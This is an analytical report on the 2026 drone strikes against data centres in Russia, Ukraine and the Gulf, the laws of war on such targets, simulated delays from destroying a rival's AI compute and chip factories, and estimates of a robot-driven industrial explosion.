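
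Two more companies were attacked within days. On 14 October a drone hit a site belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, at Balakovo in the Saratov region. A senior manager said the attack had not affected operations, which is plausible because Sberbank was still building the site. However, LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports problems at the bank and with its AI model, GigaChat. On 18 October a drone hit a data centre near St Petersburg belonging to VK, a social media company. CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026) reports VK's statement that its services were running normally, while LB.ua again mentions disruption. Outsiders can't easily settle these disagreements, because the Russian companies had reason to play down the damage and LB.ua had reason to play it up.

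The number of attacks is uncertain. CNews counted five Russian sites attacked in under two weeks, and LB.ua puts the October total at six of the 12 large data centres that Yandex, VK and Sberbank own. In Ukraine, the total depends on whether to include the mobile operator Kyivstar's office and the Parkovy telecommunications centre, which Russia hit in late September. Counting the data centres named in reports from the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia gives about 18 attacks up to 2 December, or 20 with those two sites. That total leaves out any unreported attacks, and probably some that local newspapers reported.

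### Did the attacks work?

LB.ua argues that Ukraine's attacks worked better than Russia's. Russia's digital services are more centralised, so each hit affects more people. Repairs could take months, partly because sanctions mean Russia takes longer to buy advanced chips and pays several times more for them. LB.ua also says the damage disrupts military supply and has made Russian bot networks less active.

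Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, agrees that Russia would struggle to replace the equipment, since it has to import most of it and the whole world is competing for the same machines. But he also says that nobody really knows how much damage the drones did. His remarks appear in *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026), on the Armenian news site mitk.am. The claim about bots is weaker. President Zelensky also made it, and others soon disputed it, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, from the Council on Foreign Relations.

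Yandex's quick recovery is the strongest evidence against LB.ua's view. Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* reports that the company restored its key cloud services on 23 October, 12 days after the last of the three strikes. Yandex also opened a new availability zone in 13 days, which normally takes months, and declared the emergency over from 19 November. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) gives a slightly later date for the return of key services, the end of October.

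Yandex could not recover 2.84% of the data its cloud customers had stored, because the drones had damaged the equipment too badly and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Yandex Disk, which stores people's photos and files, kept copies at several sites, and access to 99.99% of its data had been restored by 30 November. That took weeks because engineers had to reassemble racks of drives and repair damaged fragments of files. All these figures come from Yandex, which has an interest in convincing customers that their data is safe.

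Restoring a service is also different from repairing a building. Yandex brought its cloud back largely by moving customers to other locations, and the new zone offered fewer services at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The company withdrew its revenue and profit forecasts for 2026. An industry expert told Kommersant that replacing the lost capacity in the most expensive market yet would eventually raise cloud prices. The taxi business kept running while its computers were down, with drivers taking orders by telephone and receiving addresses by text message.

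Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right. The attackers destroyed or disabled buildings that their owners could not quickly replace, but the services came back wherever someone had a copy of the data and spare machines to run them on. MiroHost had both, so it could lose its whole Kyiv site and still serve 95% of its clients. Some of Amazon's customers had neither and lost everything they had stored.

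An AI developer might not recover as quickly as Yandex did. Copies of its model's weights would probably survive, but its machines would be harder to replace. Websites and payments run on ordinary servers, which a cloud company can often find elsewhere in the same country. Large AI models need accelerators, which other customers are usually already using.

Yandex's supercomputers are the closest thing to a test. The Council on Foreign Relations says that they run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace. The three machines were reportedly in buildings that the drones hit, but they may have survived. They were presumably out of action for a time, since both sites stopped completely. Losing them would be a real setback for Russian AI but a tiny one for AI in general. Their combined peak of about 70 petaflops is equivalent to a few thousand A100s, well under 1% of Colossus 2's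 computing power. All three Yandex sites together had about 115 megawatts of capacity, roughly a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle.

### What the attackers wanted

Iran attacked the Gulf sites as part of a broad retaliation against the United States and the countries that host its forces. Iranian state television said that the aim was to "identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, but an attack seems a poor way to find that out. The Conversation (2026) offers the simpler explanation that Iran may have hit them because they were easy targets. Commercial data centres are large and fairly fragile and have no air defences of their own.

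Ukraine said its strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications. A senior official who knew about the operation told mitk.am that Ukraine also wanted to show the Russians that "two can play" this game. The New York Times describes the strikes by both countries as a new front in an economic war, according to UA.News' *The NYT reported on a new front in the economic war*. Nobody involved seems to have mentioned AGI. It would have been a strange motive for Ukraine, since a university aligned with the Kremlin puts Russia as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race.

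Iran came closest to threatening frontier AI when it named the Stargate campus in the UAE as a possible target. The planned site would need five gigawatts, with OpenAI taking a fifth of it. By mid-September OpenAI had still not signed a lease, and the UAE was reportedly reviewing the plan. If the campus shrinks or moves, that would suggest that the threat of attack alone can influence where companies build, though this is a smaller result than stopping AGI.

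The attacks also give little evidence of whether one nuclear power would strike another to stop it from getting AGI. Ukraine hit a nuclear-armed country's data centres, and Russia responded with more drones. But the two countries had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, so neither had to decide whether the target was worth starting a war over, which would be the hardest decision in a preventive attack on a rival's AI.

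### Are data centres lawful targets?

The laws of war do not give data centres any special status. They divide everything that isn't a person into military objectives, which armies may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. Calling a building "critical" or "essential" does not change which category it falls into, according to a Just Security article on civilian infrastructure.

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Russia and Ukraine have joined the Protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States have not, but the same test binds them as customary law, meaning rules that states follow because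 they accept them as legally required.

A data centre usually contributes to military action through its use or its purpose, which lawyers take to mean its intended future use. Storing and processing military intelligence would count, and so would running AI that helps an army choose targets. The particular building has to be doing this work or be about to do it, so a contract between the cloud company and the army isn't enough. The advantage gained by destroying the building must also be concrete. If the army keeps copies of its data at three sites, destroying one still brings some advantage, though not much.

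A data centre that now serves online shops is not a lawful target just because it trained a military model last year, since destroying it would not stop the army from using the finished model.

The prevailing view is that an attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian must treat it as civilian. Under that rule, Iran's stated reason shows that its attack was unlawful, because an army has to find out what a building is for before bombing it.

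Suppose a cloud data centre has ten halls. Computers in one hall analyse drone footage for an army, and those in the other nine run the systems of several banks. The hall that serves the army makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it would slow the analysis, so the building passes both parts of the test. The rule of proportionality still forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to limit that harm.

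Lawyers disagree about how to count the nine bank halls. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building has become a military objective, so the attacker has to weigh harm to people and neighbouring buildings but not the loss of the banks' servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that the attacker must count the bank halls as civilian damage and consider whether a narrower method, such as a cyberattack on the army's servers, would be enough. On the Red Cross's view, the attack is much harder to justify if the army could restart its analysis at another site within an hour, and easier to justify if the army's hall holds accelerators that it can't replace.

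Indirect harm counts on both views if it is injury, death or physical damage. A failed card payment would not count on that wording, but the death of a patient because a hospital's records had vanished would. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is itself an "object". If it is, the loss of a bank's records is damage in its own right. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the possibility that an army's data might then also be a lawful target. UNIDIR also asks whether staff who keep a military system running could lose their protection as civilians.

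The public evidence isn't enough to show that the Gulf attacks were lawful. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, but it generally requires companies to store its data inside the United States or on its own bases. An army might prefer to run AI close to the fighting, where answers arrive faster, so the Gulf sites could have had some military use. Nobody has shown that they did, and The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unknown whether the attacks had hindered any army. Just Security concludes that the strikes violated the ban on attacking civilian objects if the sites had no military use and none was planned. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) takes a similar position. Mehr News calls Iran's strikes legitimate because, it says, the sites supported American operations, but that claim remains unproven.

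Ukraine's legal position also depends on facts that outsiders don't have. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told mitk.am that the strikes on Russian data centres probably broke the laws of war. Kubo Mačák, an expert on those laws, said there could be grounds for treating a data centre as a military objective if the attacker knew that it held military intelligence or powered military AI. LB.ua's general statement that Russian data centres handle military supplies and intelligence would not meet that standard, because the law requires each building to be assessed separately. A wish to retaliate or to damage Russia's economy would not meet it either.

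The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* examines a related problem in Ukraine's 21 strikes on the retailer Wildberries. Article 52 applies to particular objects, but justifying a campaign by a company's importance to the economy makes the company itself the target. Yandex is also important to the Russian economy. If that alone made all its buildings lawful targets, the same argument would apply to almost any large cloud company in any war.

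A country at peace would first need a lawful reason to launch a preventive strike on a rival's AI, such as the strikes on Chinese data centres that CNAS wants Washington to study. The UN Charter largely forbids the use of force except in self-defence. Even with a lawful reason, the country would have to apply Article 52 to each building. A campus running the enemy's military AI could easily qualify as a target, but a strike on one training a model that might make the rival too powerful in a few years would be much harder to justify, because Article 52 requires a definite military advantage, not a possible future one.

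## How far would destroying data centres and chip factories set a rival back?

A very large attack on a rival's compute would probably delay its AI by a few months to a few years. The 2026 drone strikes hit one company's buildings at a time, and Yandex had its main cloud services back within weeks. To keep a great power from building superintelligence, a state would have to destroy most of that country's compute and then stop the country from replacing it.

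One analyst has simulated attacks of that size on the United States and China. The debate over MAIM is mostly about whether a leader would dare to carry out the threat, and the analyst thought nobody could settle this without knowing how much would have to be destroyed. A government that could end a rival's project by hitting one building would be far more tempted to attack than one that had to hit dozens.

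### How the simulation works

The simulation starts from a target amount of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new algorithm trains an equally good model with half the arithmetic, the developer's effective compute doubles. The analyst took the targets from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is the effective compute needed to train an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and another is the amount needed for superintelligence. The attacker wants to keep its rival from training a model with that much effective compute for as long as possible.

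The analyst then forecast how much compute each country would have if nobody attacked, by taking an existing forecast of global growth and dividing the total between countries. This gave China 9% by the time of the strike. Other researchers had estimated about 14%, but the analyst expected the United States to close off some of China's legal imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. The 9% figure looks reasonable, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States.

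A country that loses its chips also finds better algorithms more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do some of the research. It still keeps the algorithms it has already found.

The analyst then removed some of the compute from the forecast and recalculated when the defender would reach the target. The delay is the difference between the two dates. The simulation varied the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hit the chip supply chain, whether the attacks continued, and whether the defender gathered its remaining chips into one project.

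### From a single strike to a sustained campaign

The smallest attacks in the simulation hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain, but not both. Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute barely changed when it reached the target. The country adds more compute each year than it did the year before, so even a loss of 90% soon becomes small compared with the total.

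Attacks on the supply chain worked much better if they came early. About ten factories at most make or package the most advanced AI chips. The analyst estimated that losing them would remove more than 90% of future compute for years, even if the makers of chipmaking machines and memory were not hit. The longest delay from this kind of attack was nearly ten times the longest from hitting data centres alone.

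Destroying chip factories loses its advantage later on, because by the time a country has AI powerful enough to frighten its rivals, it has already installed most of the chips it needs. For this method to work, an attacker would therefore have to start a war before it could prove the danger.

A medium attack hits both data centres and chip factories. Combining the two did not greatly increase the longest delay, but the attack stayed effective for longer. A defender that has just lost most of its installed chips depends much more on new ones, so damage to the factories matters even late in the race.

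In the maximal attack, the attacker destroys 90% of the installed compute and damages the supply chain so that few new chips are made, then destroys 90% of the new compute that arrives each month. This causes a much longer delay, partly because research has diminishing returns to compute. If the pace of research rose with the square root of compute, for instance, losing half the chips would leave 71% of the old pace, losing 90% would leave 32%, and losing 99% would leave 10%. Losing the last few chips would therefore slow the defender's research far more than losing the first few.

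In every scenario where the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was three years or less. Across different timings, the analyst roughly estimates a delay of one to five years. An attack would therefore only delay superintelligence for a rival determined to continue.

A multi-year delay would also require hitting at least several dozen targets in a nuclear-armed country. The analyst thought this would be enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have more to destroy and is less able to use force overseas.

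### Why new chips make up the losses

A simple calculation, separate from the simulation, shows how fast the losses disappear. Suppose a country's installed compute grows 2.5 times a year and an attacker destroys 90% of it in one night. The country has a tenth of its chips left, but its suppliers go on delivering new ones on the old schedule. If the stock before the attack was 1, the stock t years later is

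0.1 + (2.5^t − 1)

where the part in brackets is what the country would have added anyway. The stock is back to 1 when 2.5^t equals 1.9, so t is ln(1.9)/ln(2.5), or about 8 months.

If the attack also cuts the supply of new chips by 90%, the stock after t years is 0.1 + 0.1 × (2.5^t − 1) = 0.1 × 2.5^t. It returns to its pre-attack level of 1 after ln(10)/ln(2.5) years, or about two and a half years.

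A country that has rebuilt its stock to the level before the attack is still behind, because the stock would otherwise have kept growing. The table shows how many months the stock is behind its original schedule.

| Attack | Immediately | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed compute destroyed once | 30 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Supply of new chips cut by 90% | 0 | 10 | 18 | 24 |
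| Both | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Bombing a country's data centres sets it back two and a half years on the first day, but the country makes up four fifths of that gap within a year. Bombing its chip factories has no effect on the first day, because every installed chip still works, but the setback grows each month. So an attacker would want to hit data centres if it needed an immediate effect, and chip factories if it could wait.

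The last row depends on the factories staying out of action. If they worked at a tenth of their planned output for two years and then returned to the original schedule, a year later the country would be only about six months behind. Returning to the original schedule is a generous assumption, because the chipmakers would also have lost two years of experience and income.

Continued attacks on new data centres would add much more delay. If only a tenth of the planned chips were made and the attacker destroyed nine tenths of those, the country would need almost five years to return to its old level.

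### How fast the stock is growing

The rate of 2.5 times a year is illustrative, but it is close to recent measurements. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the installed stock tripled in 2025. The closest figure for 2026 is a November entry in its *Data Insights*, which puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year. The January 2026 list in *Data Insights* had capacity doubling every seven months, or about 3.3 times a year, so growth seems to have slowed.

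The recovery time is not very sensitive to how fast the stock of compute grows. A country that lost 90% of its compute once would be back to its old level in 7 months if the stock tripled every year, or 11 months if it doubled. If its chip supply were also cut by 90%, recovery would take 2.1 years at the faster rate and 3.3 years at the slower one.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Another year of 2.6-fold growth would bring it to around 40 million. The chip company Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, while the world's largest data centre has about 1.4 million. At that rate, Broadcom could replace the largest data centre's computing power in less than three months, if there were somewhere to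 install the chips.

Newer chips also perform better. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Together, these trends doubled the systems' performance every nine months. At that rate of improvement per chip, a company that lost 100,000 chips could match their performance a year later with about 62,500 new ones.

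The chips need buildings and electricity. The largest AI data centres have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a financial model of data centres in which the time needed to power a site matters more to investors than energy prices or tax incentives. It also reported that projects can be stuck in long queues for permits and grid connections. In the calculation above, new chips go into buildings that the country had already planned. If the attack also damaged those buildings or their power supply, recovery would take longer than 8 months. A government could waive the permits in an emergency, but it would still have to find the electricity.

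### Replacing chip factories

Chip fabs are much harder to replace than data centres. Chipmaking can involve more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The work is also split among companies that design chips, make the silicon wafers, produce the memory, and package and test the result. A country with money and land for a new fab would still need all of these suppliers. Estimates of the time needed to build a fab range from about two to four years, depending on the country, and production then takes time to reach full volume.

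But the attacker probably needs the same factories. The analyst behind the simulation points out that China relies on Nvidia chips, bought legally or smuggled, so an attack on the factories that supply the United States would damage China's own plans. Other countries and industries also buy from these factories, so destroying them would make enemies of countries that had no part in the race.

### How concentrated is compute?

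The share of compute an attacker could destroy depends on how many sites it is spread across. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the sites Epoch AI tracks held 46% of the AI compute in use worldwide as of early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI counts 99 of these sites, which together could draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Individual sites range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000.

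Most of the tracked sites are in the United States. If all of them were, they would hold about 64% of American compute (46% divided by the American share of 72%). By the same calculation as before, the country would take about six and a half months to replace a one-time loss of that size. So even an attack on every site on the list would probably leave the United States with more than a third of its compute before it replaced anything.

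In the simulation, the analyst extrapolated from Epoch's records and expected compute to become more concentrated, with most of a country's total in a few dozen sites if companies kept building ever larger ones. Epoch AI's figures give this some support, since 13 large American sites already held about 15% of the world's compute in November 2025. But such records are incomplete. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* captured only an estimated 10% to 20% of existing capacity, and the missing sites are more likely to be small or secret. An attacker relying on a similar list would tend to overestimate the share of a rival's compute it had destroyed.

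Ownership of AI chips is much more concentrated than their location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This makes the chips easier for a government to take over, but not easier to bomb, because each company spreads them over many sites.

### Pooling the surviving chips

After an attack, the defender's government could give most of the remaining compute to its leading AI laboratory. In the simulation, the laboratory gets 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of what the country builds afterwards. It stops serving customers, who had been using 37% of its compute, and puts everything into research, training and experiments. These changes almost cancel the delay from a medium attack.

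Epoch AI's figures show how that is possible. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 10.8 million H100-equivalents (72% of 15 million), and OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million. If 37% of OpenAI's compute went to customers, about 1.07 million was left for research. Suppose an attacker then destroyed 90% of all American compute, evenly. About 1.08 million H100-equivalents would survive. If 90% of those went to OpenAI's research, it would have 0.97 million, about nine tenths of what it had before the attack.

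An attacker that only cut off new chips, as in a blockade, would do even worse, and could speed up American AI for a time. The United States would lose none of its installed compute, and if its government were frightened into pooling compute, one laboratory could have about 9.7 million H100-equivalents, more than five times what OpenAI had in total. In the simulation, too, pooling after a weak attack could leave the leading laboratory with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

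The surviving chips would be of different kinds and scattered among many smaller sites, so even when pooled they would be better suited to running thousands of separate experiments than to one enormous training run. Pooling would also leave the rest of the country in the example with about 0.1 million H100-equivalents, 1% of the original total. The factories, offices and army units that relied on AI would lose nearly all of it. An attacker that mainly wanted to shut down the rival's running AI workforce would therefore have succeeded, even if the rival's next model arrived on time.

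Pooling the surviving compute also offsets less of the loss as the leading laboratories take a larger share of the total. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If a laboratory already had half the country's compute and used 37% of it to serve customers, pooling after a 90% loss would restore only about 29% of its old research compute. China may concentrate its compute deliberately. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, predicts that Beijing will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. That would help China in peacetime, but it would have less to gain from pooling after an attack and more of its compute in one place.

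### Would the defender keep building?

The 8-month recovery and most of the simulation's other results depend on the defender being willing to rebuild. The analyst acknowledged that investors and insurers might refuse to pay for new data centres after an attack. If construction fell to half the planned pace, a country that had lost 90% of its compute would need about 13 months to return to its old level, and if construction stopped, it would never recover. The assumption that the defender will rebuild is probably the one most likely to make the real delay longer than the simulated one.

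Data-centre builders already depend on outside money. Epoch AI projected that five of the largest companies would spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026. Its study of Anthropic's expansion found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth, but that finding applies to peacetime.

A government could pay for rebuilding instead. Epoch puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, which is well within what countries spend on defence in wartime. An enemy attack on its data centres would also give the government an obvious reason to think them important. It is much less certain that the government would keep paying for years while the enemy kept destroying what it built.

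### Would algorithms keep improving?

Progress in algorithms shortens the delay, since it lets a country do more with the chips it has. In the earlier case where both the data centres and the chip supply are down 90%, physical compute takes two and a half years to recover. If algorithms made each chip three times as useful every year, effective compute would return to its old level in about 14 months. If the shortage of chips slowed that improvement to 1.7 times a year, recovery would take about 19 months.

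The simulation builds in a strong version of this effect by allowing an intelligence recursion to become an intelligence explosion, which is why no scenario stops the defender for good. If AI turns out to be less useful for research than the simulation assumes, or if progress depends more on large training runs, attacks on compute would cause longer delays. But once a few thousand surviving chips could run AI researchers good enough to keep improving themselves, destroying the other chips would achieve little.

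People who expect an intelligence explosion have the most reason to fear a rival's project, but the least reason to think that bombing it would set it back for long. People who don't expect one would predict longer delays but see less need for them.

### What if the attacker hit more than compute?

The simulation covers only attacks on compute. A real attacker would have other options, many of them non-violent. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists interference through space systems, cyberattacks and weak points in supply chains. It also suggests that an adversary could use information campaigns to stir up local opposition to data centres and the electricity and water projects that serve them. Any of these would lengthen the delay if it worked. Slowing construction might be especially useful to an attacker, because new construction replaces what the rival has lost.

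Researchers' knowledge would be the hardest thing to remove. The people who designed the last model would still know how they did it, and would have copies of their code and weights. In the calculations above, the country loses machines but no skill, so it can start again at once with whatever hardware it can find.

### Would the war stay limited?

The simulated delays also don't account for a wider war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that states could eliminate a rival's programme, since cyberattacks might fail and a strike on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. It also warns that leaders could miscalculate in a crisis, when they would have to make decisions under time pressure with huge streams of AI-generated data.

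A general war could make the delay much longer by wrecking the power stations, ports and factories that AI depends on. It could also shorten the delay, because governments at war spend money and override objections in ways they otherwise can't, and a country that had treated AI as a commercial business might turn it into a military programme. The analyst adds that an attack would make the time gained less useful, because it would convince the rival that it was in danger, push its best work into secret or protected sites, and leave less chance of the two countries agreeing on safety.

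The attacker's own losses matter too, because it wants to improve its position relative to its rival. Suppose China destroyed 90% of American compute and lost nothing itself. The United States would fall from 72% of the world's pre-war compute to about 7%, just below China's 10%. If both countries then kept adding chips at their old rates, the United States would be ahead again in less than three weeks. If the United States struck back and destroyed 90% of China's compute too, it would still have about seven times as much as China, as it did before the war.

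## Why would robot factories be targets?

A state with ten million expert AI workers might soon design a better missile, but people or machines would still have to mine the metal and make and assemble the parts. People could do this under the AI's direction. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describe three phases. AI-directed human labour comes first, then machines that copy themselves, then manufacturing that is precise down to the atom. A country can't manufacture people, so AI-directed labour raises output only until everyone who can work is working well.

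*The Industrial Explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025) describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories, which build still more. Hadshar and Davidson argue that AI would need such factories, as well as great intelligence, to transform the world quickly. If they are right, a state that feared its rival's AGI would also have reason to fear the rival's robot factories. It could destroy a factory with a missile, but not every copy of the AI's weights.

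### How fast could robots multiply a state's industry?

The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he defines AGI as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and accepts that today's systems are not close to it. He reasons that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

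Binder then asks how fast an economy could grow if it could build its own workers. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. These tables, together with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, give the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's mines, power plants and factories are worth 100. In a year they produce goods worth 80, after subtracting the materials and power they use, and equipment worth 10 wears out. If robots can staff whatever the country builds, it can put all 80 into new capacity and start the next year with 170. At that rate its industry doubles in about 16 months. If people have to staff the new factories, most would have no workers, so the country consumes most of the goods instead.

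Using tables for 402 American industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year with 2017 production methods and no new technology. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, from the longer series behind the article, he lets production methods adapt to robots and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week.

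These are maximum rates for an economy already organised around growth, whereas today's economies are organised around consumers. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the transition. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States now makes little of them compared with what rapid growth would need. Energy grows the slowest of the important sectors, because it is already large and power stations are expensive. If the country invested half its income and new capital took six months to come into use, energy output would double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3 years.

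### What could slow it down?

Binder considers several limits and thinks none would stop the growth. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc would become two to three times as capital-intensive to mine over the first few doublings, but mining is such a small part of the economy that this hardly matters. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would slow growth, making the doubling time closer to two years. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers.

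The cost of robots and computing matters more than the article implies. Binder writes there that a tenfold rise in their cost would not change the growth rate much. In the more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the doubling time in the central case is about 15 months if machines run for the same hours as now. It rises to just over two years if robots and computing are ten times as expensive. That would still be extraordinary growth, but a rival would have much longer to respond.

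A shortage of precision parts could slow robot production in the early years. A humanoid robot needs motors, gears and sensors that few factories make in large numbers, and Binder notes that the machine tools needed to build robots are also scarce. He checks his model against Epoch AI's 2025 study of the supply chains for these components. Epoch thought factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, and found that output of more established kinds of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months.

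Chips cause the most disagreement. One commenter on Binder's series expected advanced chipmaking to be the main obstacle because it is so complex and its suppliers take so long to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could allow for long lead times by expanding sooner. But spending more doesn't always speed up chipmaking. Binder admitted that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that one of his broader sectors could contain a bottleneck he had missed.

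All these estimates assume that AGI exists and can run machines. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is a Forethought interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work showed an industrial explosion was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was. That seems fair, because the tables list how much steel a factory needs but contain no evidence on whether an AI will be able to fix a jammed conveyor belt.

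### What would a lead be worth?

If two states start with equal industry and one's doubles every year while the other's does not grow, the first is 2^t times as large after t years. It is ten times as large after about 3.3 years and a hundred times as large after about 6.6. If the rival grows at the same pace but starts two years later, the first state's industry stays four times as large. The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times.

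| Doubling time | Example | Years to a tenfold gap if the rival does not grow | Value of a two-year lead if the rival follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Binder's faster case | 1.7 | 16 times the output |
| 1 year | Binder's main estimate | 3.3 | 4 times |
| 20 months | Half of output reinvested | 5.5 | 2.3 times |
| 3 years | China's factory robots, 2021 to 2024 | 10 | 1.6 times |
| 8 years | The world's factory robots in 2025 | 27 | 1.2 times |

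The last two examples are real, and they show how far present growth is from an industrial explosion. China's stock of industrial robots rose from just over 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The world's stock grew by 9% in 2025.

The table also leaves out the slow start. In Binder's model, a tenfold gap in energy output would take about five years to open if machines ran day and night and construction caused no delays, and about eight years at today's operating hours. A two-year lead is also worth less at first. If energy output doubled in 4.3 years and again in the next 2.3, the leader's would have quadrupled after 6.6 years, by which time its rival's would have slightly more than doubled. The leader would then have less than twice its rival's energy output, although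 its lead in machinery, and so perhaps in weapons, could be larger.

Years earlier, contributors to online forums had worked out how a state that could outproduce everyone else might defend itself against nuclear missiles. An interceptor usually costs more than the missile it stops, so an attacker can respond to missile defences by building more missiles. But if stopping a missile costs ten times as much as building one, a state with ten times its rival's output can keep up by spending the same share of its output. One contributor thought an advantage of 10 to 100 times would be enough. The state could also dig bunkers for its population. Its rivals would see their nuclear deterrent losing its value and would have to decide whether to use it first.

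Others replied that all of this would take time, so rivals would see the factories going up and respond, for instance by building more warheads. Missile defence would also have to be almost perfect. If a rival fired 1,000 warheads and the defences stopped 99% of them, ten would still arrive. One person who believed the robot state would have the advantage thought its rivals would still hold back, because a nuclear war would certainly destroy their cities, while the new power might never attack them.

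### What would destroying the factories achieve?

Damage to an industry that builds itself lasts longer than damage to data centres. A country that lost 90% of its data centres once could return to its old level in about eight months, because undamaged chip fabs would keep supplying it. A robot industry would lose some of the factories it needed to make replacements. If it doubled every year and lost 90% of everything, it would take 3.3 years to regain its old size and would stay 3.3 years behind its old schedule. Losing half would set it back one year.

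To stop the industry growing, an attacker would have to destroy half of it every year, but only about 15% a year during the slow start, when energy output takes 4.3 years to double. That gives the attacker a reason to act early. But early on, the rest of the economy would still be much larger than the automated part and could help to rebuild it. In Binder's simplest model, total output would double in about five years if the United States put 13% of its GDP a year into the automated sector, and in about 12 years if it put in only 0.1%. An attack that forced a rival to continue with a programme 130 times smaller would therefore delay that doubling by only about seven years.

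Other industries might matter more than robot factories. In Binder's model, making robots is a minor constraint compared with producing energy and raw materials, and the fastest-growing economy consists mainly of machinery, metals and construction. If an attacker destroyed only the plants that assemble robots, the rival might be able to replace them fairly quickly. To cause a long delay, the attacker would have to strike much of the country's heavy industry, which would mean a far larger war and much more harm to civilians.

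### Where does robot production stand in 2026?

Factories already use many robots, but few resemble the workers in these scenarios. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in use, most of which are arms that do a narrow job in a fixed place. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, including 354,000 (59%) in China and about 38,500 in the United States. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which means growth of about 7% a year after 2026.

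Humanoid robots are much rarer, though their numbers are growing faster. Companies shipped just over 13,000 in 2025, about 85% of them made by Chinese firms, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla and Figure AI, the best-known American makers, each shipped a few hundred at most.

Nobody agrees on the total for the first half of 2026.

- The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids, more than 97% of them Chinese, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).
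- Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*.
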